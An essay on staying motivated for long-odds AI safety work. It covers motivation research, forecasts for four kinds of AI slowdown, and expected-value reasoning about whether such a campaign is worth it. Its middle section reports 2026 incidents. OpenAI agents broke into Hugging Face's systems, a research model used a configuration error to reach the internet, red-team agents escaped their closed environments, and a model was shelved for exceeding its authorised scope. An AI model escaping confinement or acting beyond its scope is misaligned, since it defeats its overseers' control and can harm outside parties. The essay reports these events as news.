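# Sustaining effort on AI safety work that seems unlikely to succeed

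## Why low odds make work hard to sustain

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some people in the field expect their own projects to fail. They have compared the alternatives and concluded that their project is still the best use of their time, but they find it hard to keep going. Akash (2023) raised this difficulty in *Fighting without hope*, posted on 1 March 2023 to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out where money and labour do the most good. Akash asked readers to explain in the comments how people actually find motivation without hope.

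Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied under *Fighting without hope* the next day. He wrote that many people could use "new tips, tricks, and mind-hacks" for staying motivated in causes that seem unlikely to succeed, such as slowing down AI until alignment research catches up. He also argued for staying committed even after losing hope.

### Slowing AI as a long shot

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. A general system can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas an older program might only play chess. Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment is difficult because developers train these systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so nobody can look up what a system will do in a situation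 its training did not cover.

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, and a pause is a slowdown that stops some work for a time. The case for a slowdown is that if AI systems are gaining ability faster than researchers are learning to align them, delay gives the researchers more time.

In early 2023 a slowdown looked improbable. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, Microsoft had announced a further investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI in January, and Google had responded with its own chatbot in February. A company that stopped alone risked losing customers and staff to rivals while slowing the field only a little. Governments faced a similar problem. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, largely to keep a lead, which gave it a reason not to slow down. There was also no one to enforce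 an agreement. No treaty covered frontier AI, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and the United States had no law written to stop a dangerous training run. The prospects have changed since, but someone who started working for a slowdown in the month of Akash's post had good reason to expect to fail.

### Hope and effort

Akash first separates three things. Epistemic hope is believing that one's plan is likely to work. Emotional hope is feeling good about the plan, whatever its odds. Effort is the time, energy and resources one puts into it.

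Good odds, good feelings and hard work usually go together. Alice, one of three invented characters in the post, gives her plan an 80 percent chance, feels good about it and works hard. Bob gives his plan less than 10 percent, but he also feels good and works hard, because he knows how hard the problem is and is proud of himself and his colleagues for taking it on. Carol has the same odds as Bob, but she is frustrated and disappointed with herself, and perhaps with her colleagues or her whole civilization. She still works hard. Akash lists possible reasons without choosing among them: she finds the fight dignified, distrusts her own forecast, acts from habit, wants to impress her friends, or has something to protect.

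A forecast therefore does not settle how a person feels, and Carol manages without either kind of hope. This is weak evidence because Akash made the characters up, though Akash also reports knowing people like Bob and feeling at times like Bob and at times like Carol. The distinction is more useful for avoiding the mistake of inferring that people have stopped trying because they have lost hope. Akash's example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had by then worked on the alignment problem for more than a decade. Its people had become openly pessimistic about human survival, and some readers concluded that MIRI had given up, although it was still doing research, writing, outreach and mentoring.

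*I have hope*, a post on the related forum LessWrong, uses "hope" differently, to mean the thought that success is possible and worth making more likely. Bob and Carol both have hope in this sense, but neither has what Akash calls epistemic hope. The disagreement is only about the word, but it can do harm in practice because "keep your hope up" might be advice to raise one's estimate of the odds, or only advice not to treat a small chance as zero.

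Akash's post opens with people who struggle to stay motivated or to avoid burnout, a lasting exhaustion, detachment and loss of effectiveness connected with work. But nobody in the post gives a plan less than a 10 percent chance of success and then neglects the work, picking the easy tasks and putting off the rest. Most theories of motivation would lead us to expect that response.

### What theories of motivation predict

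People give up time, money or another career now, but much of the reward comes only if the plan succeeds. When the chance of success falls, the expected reward falls while the sacrifice stays the same. Small chances are also hard to feel. Akash quotes a grim line from *Death with Dignity*, a 2022 post by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, about doubling humanity's chances of survival and only going from 0% to 0%. Going from one in a thousand to two in a thousand is a doubling, but both round to 0%. Work at long odds also brings few successes along the way. One commenter on *Fighting without hope*, who works in health care in Uganda, reported having far less of this trouble.

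Psychologists have a formal version of the reasoning, expectancy–value theory, which explains what people choose, how hard they try and how long they persist by two beliefs: how likely they think success is, and how much they value it. An early and very exact form of it comes from Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*. He multiplied three quantities: the strength of a person's motive to achieve (M), the person's own estimate of the chance of success (P), and the attraction of succeeding at that task. For the last he made a bold assumption. Success at a hard task brings more pride than success at an easy one, so he set its attraction at 1 − P. That gives

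motivation to achieve = M × P × (1 − P)

which is largest when P is one half. With M set at 1, an even chance yields 0.25. Alice's 80 percent yields 0.16, and a 10 percent chance, the most that Bob or Carol would allow, yields 0.09. At one percent the figure is about 0.01, a twenty-fifth of the peak.

Under the formula, repeated failure should further reduce motivation for anyone who starts from long odds. If someone fails at a task they thought 80 percent likely to succeed, their estimate drops towards one half and their motivation should rise. Someone who started below one half should lose motivation from the first failure, because their estimate moves further from one half, where motivation peaks. Atkinson thought some people persist so well after setbacks because they rated their chances highly to begin with.

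He treated the motive to avoid failure the same way. Failing at an easy task is humiliating and failing at a nearly impossible one is not, so the threat of failure, like the attraction of success, peaks at even odds. People who fear failure more than they wish to achieve should therefore choose tasks that are either very easy or close to hopeless. This prediction is awkward for a field full of long shots, because it means people could take up a hopeless cause for reasons unrelated to the cause. An experiment that Norman Feather ran in the 1960s fits the prediction. He gave students an unsolvable puzzle, telling some that most students solved it and others that hardly any did. Lecture slides from the Personality Project, a teaching site, report how many persisted. When the stated chance of success was 5 percent, six of the eight more fearful students persisted, compared with two of the nine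 who were keener on achievement. When it was 70 percent, three of nine fearful students and six of eight keener ones persisted. With 34 students and one puzzle, this is weak evidence at most, and it doesn't justify attributing a fear of failure to anyone who works on a slowdown.

The tests of the main curve used equally small tasks. Atkinson offered college women a modest cash prize for good performance on two 20-minute tasks, and varied the odds by telling each woman how many people she was competing against and how many prizes there were. The women performed better at middling odds than at the extremes. David McClelland had five-year-olds toss rings at a peg from any distance they liked. Those with a strong achievement motive more often chose a moderate distance, while the others tended to stand right over the peg or hopelessly far away. In both experiments, the strongly motivated group's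 results peaked when the chance of success was about one in three. Atkinson suggested that this was because a strong wish to succeed makes the odds look better than they are. According to the Personality Project slides, later ring-toss studies also found a hump-shaped curve whose peak was not at one half.

Atkinson's formula fits tossing rings better than campaigning for a slowdown, because he was modelling pride and embarrassment and restricted the theory to situations where those are what is at stake. A campaigner who believes that unaligned AI could kill everyone wants the slowdown for its own sake, and its value doesn't depend on how hard it is to achieve. Without the 1 − P term, motivation rises with the odds instead of peaking in the middle, and a big enough prize can make up for a small chance. The model also implies that people should hardly mind failing at a very hard task, but Carol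 minds a great deal because she dreads the consequence of failing, not the embarrassment.

Later versions of the theory drop the assumption that difficulty fixes value. Wigfield and Eccles (2000), in *Expectancy–Value Theory of Achievement Motivation*, divide the value of a task into four parts: the importance of doing it well, the enjoyment of doing it, its usefulness for one's plans, and its cost, which covers effort, lost alternatives and emotional strain. Researchers applied these later models in real settings, whereas tests of Atkinson's theory often relied on laboratory tasks (Wigfield, Tonks and Klauda, 2009). Most of this later research took place in schools. In questionnaire studies that followed American pupils over several years, pupils' beliefs about their ability and their expectations of success were the best predictors of their later marks in mathematics, better than their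 earlier marks. But the value they placed on mathematics was the best predictor of whether they meant to keep taking it, and whether they did.

If the pattern carried over to adults working at long odds, someone could keep choosing a cause for its importance while the quality of their daily work declined. Carol's reasons for staying do seem to be about value. But mathematics lessons are very different from political campaigns, and "expectancy" means something different in each. Wigfield and Eccles asked pupils how well they expected to do. The psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished the belief that one can carry out a task from the belief that carrying it out will lead to a given result. A policy researcher may be certain that she can write a good brief on AI regulation and equally certain that no legislature will act on it. Her low odds concern the result, while the school studies measured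 something closer to confidence in doing the task. Those studies also focused on importance, enjoyment and usefulness and largely left out cost, although emotional cost is what sets Carol apart from Bob.

Research on employees raises a doubt about whether motivation equals chance times value. If it did, a chance near zero would make motivation low almost regardless of the value. Van Eerde and Thierry (1996), in *Vroom's expectancy models and work-related criteria*, pooled 77 studies that tried to predict effort, among other things, using the best-known workplace version of the formula. In that version, Victor Vroom combined a person's expectation that effort will lead to performance, the belief that performance will lead to certain outcomes, and the worth of those outcomes to the person. In a later summary of the non-experimental studies, Van Eerde and Thierry reported that the combined models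 correlated with the results no better on average than the individual components did. Expectation and value therefore both seem to matter at work, but the formula isn't a reliable way to calculate how much motivation remains at a 5 percent chance.

Researchers still use the theory and still dispute it. In *Motivation, Achievement, and Situated Expectancy–Value Theory*, Eccles, Wigfield and colleagues (2027) defend it against a complaint by Kou Murayama and Luise von Keyserlingk that current theories of motivation are old and often fail to specify how their parts affect one another. They also point out that people choose among the options they have, which applies directly to long shots. A project with a 10% chance of success may be discouraging compared with a secure career but quite attractive compared with other safety projects that have a 2% chance.

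Goal-setting research seems to contradict the claim that low odds make work hard to sustain. In *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*, a 2002 review of some 35 years of work, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reported that people given specific, hard goals outperform people given easy goals or told to do their best. They also reported that performance keeps rising with difficulty as long as people are committed to the goal and able to reach it. The evidence comes from laboratory exercises and ordinary jobs. In one case, drivers who had been loading logging trucks to around 60 percent of the legal weight were given a target of 94 percent and soon reached about 90.

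The contradiction is smaller than it looks. A hard target lowers the chance of fully reaching it but raises the standard people work to, so they do more. Among people with the same target, the more confident ones still tend to do better. The drivers also controlled how they loaded their trucks and could see the result the same day, and a load that missed the target could still be much heavier than the old ones. A campaigner controls what she writes and whom she calls, but other people decide whether AI development slows. Goal-setting research gives her a reason to set demanding targets for her own output, but little reason to think she will work harder because the final outcome is improbable. People commit more readily to goals they believe they can reach, so long odds may weaken the commitment that the effect of hard targets depends on.

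### Choosing the work and keeping at it

Atkinson began his paper by separating two questions that a theory of motivation has to answer: why a person chooses one course of action over another, and how hard and how long the person then pursues it. People who work at long odds face both questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

Whether to do the work depends on the odds, what success would be worth, the harm the work might do and what else the person could be doing, and the answer may be no. If the answer is yes, how to keep doing it is a practical question of mood, habit, company and rest. Talking oneself into better odds in order to feel better biases the estimate on which the first decision depends, while someone who quits after a bad month may have mistaken tiredness for a judgement about the plan. The questions are related, and Akash recommends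 examining a spell of low motivation in case it carries information about the plan. But Akash also asked commenters not to debate whether low hope was justified, which kept the thread on the practical question and left open whether to do the work, a question that for a slowdown starts with the odds.

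## Estimating the chance that AI development will be slowed

People who say that slowing AI won't work can mean quite different things. One may think that no company will ever interrupt its training, another that Washington and Beijing will never sign a treaty. Companies did interrupt training in 2026, and there is still no treaty, so whether the pessimists were right depends on what they were predicting. It helps to split the forecast into four outcomes and to say what would count as each one happening:

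- One leading company stops some of its frontier training for safety reasons for more than a week.
- Several leading companies hold back on shared terms, and each can tell whether the others are keeping to them.
- A national law lets a regulator delay a training run. At present this mostly means American law, because most of the leading companies are American.
- The United States, China and any other country able to build frontier AI accept limits that inspectors can check, and the limits last until alignment is adequate.

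A forecast also needs a date. The end of 2028 is a convenient one, because Donald Trump's presidency ends three weeks later.

A single number for "a slowdown" usually ends up describing the international agreement, since nothing else on the list would clearly give alignment researchers all the time they need. That number is small because several things have to go right. Suppose a campaigner gives a US law a 20 percent chance. If it passes, she gives China a 25 percent chance of accepting matching limits. She thinks it's an even bet that inspectors could catch cheating, and gives the deal a 40 percent chance of then lasting long enough. Her chance for the whole route is

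0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.01

or one percent. If her work raised the chance of the law from 20 to 30 percent, the total would rise to 1.5 percent. Half a percentage point feels like nothing. But she would also have added a one-in-ten chance of a law that might do some good even if China never signed anything, and the single number hides that. Her figures are only an illustration, though the one for the law is close to the estimate defended below.

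A cruder version of the mistake is to round small effects down to zero. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, suspected that people worried about AI often do this, treating a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all and a regulation that won't obstruct every dangerous project as worthless. She admitted that the diagnosis might be unfair, but it does describe a common way of arguing about six-week pauses.

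### Technologies that people held back

A forecaster with little direct evidence can start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened. Grace collected valuable technologies that seemed to progress much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. Her list includes nuclear energy, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. The most striking example is vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also points out that valuable technologies can stall when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould could kill bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

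The list is good evidence against the idea that technology can't be stopped. But we can't get a percentage from it without a matching list of technologies that people tried and failed to hold back. The hydrogen bomb would be on that second list. In 1949 the American government's own scientific advisers recommended against developing it, and President Truman went ahead a few months later. Matthijs Maas, who has studied technological restraint, describes a bias in the other direction. Historians probably miss many decisions not to build something, because a technology that nobody deployed leaves little to study.

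The closest precedent for companies pausing together comes from biology. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until someone had assessed the hazards. Researchers largely complied. The following February about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

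But biologists in 1974 were a small community funded largely by public grants, so the main American funder could enforce the rules by withholding money, and hardly any company had a product at stake. They also knew how to follow the rules, which mostly required keeping microbes inside the laboratory. They could end their moratorium after seven months because the safety problem had a workable solution, and nobody can promise that alignment has one.

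Countries have held back from human genetic engineering without a treaty. Grace notes that it would make a country more competitive and that hardly anyone pursues it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison. This is some evidence that restraint doesn't require a world government. But the comparison with AI is weak on incentives. A country that edited embryos would wait a generation for any advantage and face widespread disgust, while frontier AI earns money within months and hundreds of millions of people already use it.

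Arms control is the natural comparison for the international agreement, and Grace counts nuclear non-proliferation as an impressive success. The non-proliferation treaty has inspectors and has been in force since 1970. However, it mainly keeps countries without nuclear weapons from getting them, whereas a slowdown would have to bind the countries in the lead. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did bind the leading powers, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

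These cases suggest that in 2023 nobody should have estimated the chance of a short pause by one company, or even several, at close to zero. They give much less reason to expect a lasting, verified limit on a technology that the strongest states are competing to build.

### Pauses by single companies

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Governments did pay more attention to the risks. At Bletchley Park in England that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about them, but it didn't commit anyone to slowing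 down.

Pessimists about a slowdown continued to be right for three years. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had presented itself as a careful company, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A campaigner who lowered her estimate of the chance of a slowdown that month was responding sensibly to the evidence.

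In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their closed environments, and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber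 Incidents* adds that OpenAI barred internet access for frontier training.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By 26 November, less than two months after the planned date, OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra 6.2, according to *AI #196*, part of a weekly AI news review by Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi).

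On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

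Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but careful blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post also found the delay in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and concedes that something in the schedule probably did move, since a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing new Claude models during the autumn.

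The work itself has also sped up, which is a bigger reason for caution. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WPXI also reports. Even if Anthropic had stopped all its work for six weeks, which is much more than it did, a year at the doubled speed would still bring nearly 1.8 times as much progress as the year before.

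The forecast that no company would stop was wrong, and the chance that some leading company will again stop for more than a week before the end of 2028 is now probably above 90 percent. Someone who was pessimistic about gaining time for alignment research has much less to retract.

### Coordination between companies

The pauses did not overlap. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) compared the August lull to the yellow flag in a motor race, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. By the time Anthropic delayed its own training, OpenAI had been training again for at least a month.

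The companies have nevertheless moved towards agreeing on terms. More than 1,100 people signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it appeared in July. In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-step plan. Under the plan, which he restates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI promised the same.

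On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors. Even if an auditor discovers that a company is training something dangerous, the accord does not oblige the company to stop.

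OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closer to the outcome on the list. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. They cite the competitive disadvantage of their September pause as a reason for common standards, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). The argument is sound, because a company that stops alone cannot tell whether its rivals are stopping too.

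Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that the score is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures.

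TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the companies' promise to give evaluators full access but finds that they are not keeping it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. If a company hesitates to show its work to an evaluator it invited, companies that distrust each other will find mutual inspection even harder.

AI companies are clearly more likely to coordinate on slowing development than they were in 2023, when they would hardly discuss it. A one in four chance that they do so by the end of 2028 seems reasonable, counting only coordination in which each company can check the others. A joint statement of principles is much more likely but would not count.

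### A law that can delay training

By December, Congress had several serious proposals before it. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, though it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and creating a federal department for AI (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

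Three more bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts the most comprehensive so far, and calls it remarkable that none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws.

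The MONITOR bill would require approval before a company releases a model, but the company could presumably still train the model and use it internally without approval. OpenAI's September incident involved a research model that it had not released. Amodei asks for more in his November essay, including a power to block training as well as release when safety has not kept up with capability.

The elections of 3 November improved the chances of a law to slow AI development. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and he said at a summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every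 Democrat voted to override, around 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them against their own party's president.

The more likely route is a bill that Trump agrees to sign. He is less consistent than his speeches suggest. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing system as in effect a formal version of what his administration already does. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation in its briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

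Polls are of limited help in estimating this chance. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combines two issues, so someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills gives the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. The more than 40 ballot measures that voters passed were about data centres.

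In April 2023 YouGov found 69 percent of Americans in favour of "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". That spring the research organisation Rethink Priorities used different wording and found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey in which 64 percent of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, a position the institute campaigns for. The 18-point gap between the 2023 polls suggests that many people have no firm view, and the pollsters did not mention the downsides of a slowdown in any of these questions.

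A federal law that can delay AI training seems to have about a 20 percent chance of passing by the end of 2028. The chance would be higher for a law that can only delay release. In early 2023, when Congress had no such bill to vote on, two or three percent would have been a defensible estimate.

### An international agreement

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the American treasury secretary said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed when they met in China in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

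Neither step limits the training of frontier AI or provides for inspectors. Mistrust is also high. The United States still limits chip exports, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Chinese critics have dismissed the American calls to pace the frontier as a "Cold War tactic".

Amodei himself calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His forecast deserves some weight because he knows the industry, and some discount because he runs a company that a full pause would hurt. TheZvi complains that Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Without that answer, readers can't tell how much of the objection is about China. (Whether a slowdown could backfire by helping the less careful developers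 is part of deciding whether to work for one.)

The events of 2026 therefore improved the odds of talks much more than the odds of a lasting agreement. The two governments now have a channel for negotiating limits, which they lacked in 2023. But if AI is improving twice as fast, they also have less time to use it. The chance of a verified agreement that is in place by the end of 2028 and lasts until alignment is adequate still seems to be about one or two percent. That estimate has barely changed since 2023, so it doesn't reflect most of what has happened since then.

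### What campaigning caused and what incidents caused

The timing suggests that incidents were the main cause of the company pauses. Campaigners asked for a pause from March 2023 onwards and got none for more than three years. OpenAI then paused within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, and paused again as soon as another of its models got onto the internet. The second case is especially clear, because OpenAI gave the incident as its reason and spent the 11-day pause on security repairs. It would probably have stopped to make those repairs even if nobody had campaigned for a slowdown.

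It is harder to tell what caused Anthropic's delay. The company denies that an incident caused it, and the prospectus says the delay was meant to protect the model from theft. Pressure from inside the industry may have contributed. TechRadar notes that several chief executives began calling for a slowdown just after one of Anthropic's leading researchers resigned, and a resignation in protest is a form of campaigning. But the calls also came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, so we can't tell from the timing whether the resignation or the break-in prompted them.

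Campaigning probably matters more for laws, because even after an incident, someone has to have worked out what a regulator should measure and who could measure it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, existed before the summer's incidents, and both were able to search OpenAI's systems for weaknesses afterwards. Campaigners have a weaker claim to credit for voters' views, because much of the anger in the midterm elections was about data centres, and local opponents of data centres often have nothing to do with AI safety.

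A campaigner can put this into her forecast by asking what happens with and without another serious incident. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance of one by the end of 2028. With a bill and a coalition ready, she gives a law a 35 percent chance if the incident happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20

If nobody had prepared anything, the chance of a law after an incident might be only 15 percent, and the overall chance would fall to 10 percent. On these invented numbers, the preparation adds ten percentage points, although it causes no incident and may look useless for years. Anyone who took 2026 as proof that the letters worked has reason for caution, because in the same calculation her chance of a law is 5 percent if the next two years are quiet.

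### Two ways to get the estimate wrong

Someone who is tired or disappointed has a reason to find the cause hopeless, because they would then have no obligation to keep working on it. Their pessimism may still be correct, so telling them to be more positive doesn't help. They can test it by writing down, before the news arrives, which events would raise each of the four estimates and by roughly how much. Suppose someone said in 2023 that no company would ever stop for safety, and now says that 11 days is too short to matter. They may well be right about the 11 days, but they have replaced a failed prediction with a new one and kept the same conclusion. If they never raise any of the four estimates after good news, they are probably using the estimates to justify a decision they have already made.

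A person who needs hope in order to work tends to make the opposite error, noticing the announcement of a pause but missing the restart, or counting one event several times. Anthropic's delay is easy to count twice because it appeared in both the October prospectus and the November essay. To guard against this, she can list the bad news at the same length as the good, including the pledge that Anthropic dropped, the resumption of training on 1 October and METR's estimate of doubled speed. She should then ask someone whose motivation doesn't depend on the answer to make the four estimates from the same list. If their figure for a law is 10 percent and hers is 40, she should have to explain the difference with facts about votes and bills. If her only reason is that she couldn't keep working at 10 percent, her figure reflects her motivation rather than the chance that Congress will act.

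## Deciding whether a small chance justifies the work

A small chance of success can justify a project if success would be valuable enough. People usually weigh the two by multiplying them. The result, called the expected value, is the average benefit if one could repeat the same gamble many times. The example below calculates it for a slowdown, and all the inputs are invented.

Suppose 100 people spend a year campaigning for a binding slowdown, and raise its chance from 3 to 3.5 percent. A slowdown would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent. The campaign then lowers the risk by

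0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025

or 1 in 4,000. Each campaigner's equal share is 1 in 400,000.

If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, each campaigner's share of the reduction in risk saves 20,000 lives in expectation. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that rate, a campaigner who instead took a well-paid job and gave away $50,000 a year would save about ten people. Campaigning would save as many lives in expectation even if the campaign raised the chance of a slowdown by only 0.00025 percentage points instead of half a point.

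The half point is the input we know least about, so the huge margin for error may be less reassuring than it looks. Nobody can run the same campaign a thousand times and count how often a slowdown follows. The equal split is also doubtful, because the first ten campaigners may do most of the good and the hundredth almost none. Someone deciding whether to join should therefore estimate what one more person would add to the campaign.

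### How a slowdown could do harm

The example also assumes that a slowdown makes people safer. If it could instead raise the risk by the same five points, from 20 to 25 percent, and harm is as likely as benefit, the expected value of the campaign is zero. With a 60 percent chance of benefit and a 40 percent chance of harm, the campaign lowers the risk by 1 in 20,000, or 1 in 2 million per person. If the possible harm is twice the possible benefit, the campaign is worth running only if the chance of benefit is above two thirds.

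A campaigner needs solid reasons to think a slowdown would help before the size of the stakes can count in its favour. With stakes this large, she still saves 40 lives in expectation if the chance of benefit is 50.1 percent, but she causes 40 deaths in expectation if it is 49.9 percent, and nobody can tell those two figures apart. Many people who work on AI safety think some respected projects in their field increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones.

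One argument against a slowdown is that if only the careful developers slow down, the first extremely powerful system may come from a company or government that takes fewer precautions. Anthropic followed this reasoning in February 2026 when it decided that it would no longer pause without a significant lead. The argument is strong against stopping alone, and against a national law when foreign developers are close behind. It is much weaker against limits that bind everyone able to build frontier AI, but those are the hardest to get. Campaigners can ask for rules that take effect only once the main rivals accept them. They can also ask how much more careful the leaders are, because little is lost when a rival overtakes a company that takes nearly the same risks.

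Another argument is that a pause leads to a larger jump in capability later. A law against the largest training runs doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding more efficient methods. Suppose the computing power available for a single run doubles every six months. After a two-year pause, developers could increase the computing power they use sixteenfold at once, instead of doubling it four times with a chance to notice problems each time. Alignment researchers may also learn less during a pause, because they need capable models to experiment on.

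The main reply is that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for frontier training. They would still buy some to run existing models for their customers, so the jump would be smaller but would still happen. A law could also let developers resume in stages, with tests at each stage. The argument therefore counts mostly against a complete stop with a fixed end date, and much less against a steady speed limit.

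Delay also means losing the good that AI would have done in the meantime. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lose 6 million lives. Lowering the risk of death for 8 billion people by five percentage points would save 400 million lives in expectation, which would justify more than 60 years of delay. But a one-year pause might lower the risk by much less than five points. On these numbers, it would have to lower the risk by at least 0.075 points to be justified, and whether it could depends on how much alignment researchers would get done in a year.

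All three arguments apply to a pause that has a fixed end date and covers only American companies. The main argument against a lasting, verified international limit is the one about lost benefits. So the campaigner should estimate the chance of harm from the particular slowdown she is asking for.

### What a doubling of the odds is worth

Percentages are awkward for comparing very small chances, so some people in AI safety prefer log odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. Doubling the odds adds one bit. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring contributions to human survival this way. Speyer quotes the passage in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* and finds it hard to know how seriously to take it.

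| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 0.2% | about 0.1 |
| 1% | about 2% | about 1 |
| 50% | about 67% | about 17 |

At a 50 percent chance, the odds are one to one. Doubling them gives two to one, a chance of two in three. When the chance is very small, doubling the odds nearly doubles the chance.

The measure helps people agree on the size of a contribution even when they disagree about how much progress is needed in total. Someone who learns the first digit of a combination lock gains about 3.3 bits, whether the lock has three dials or ten. Similarly, an optimist might think that a breakthrough in alignment cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent, while a pessimist thinks it cut the risk from 99 to 98 percent. These reductions differ by a factor of ten in percentage points, but both are roughly one bit.

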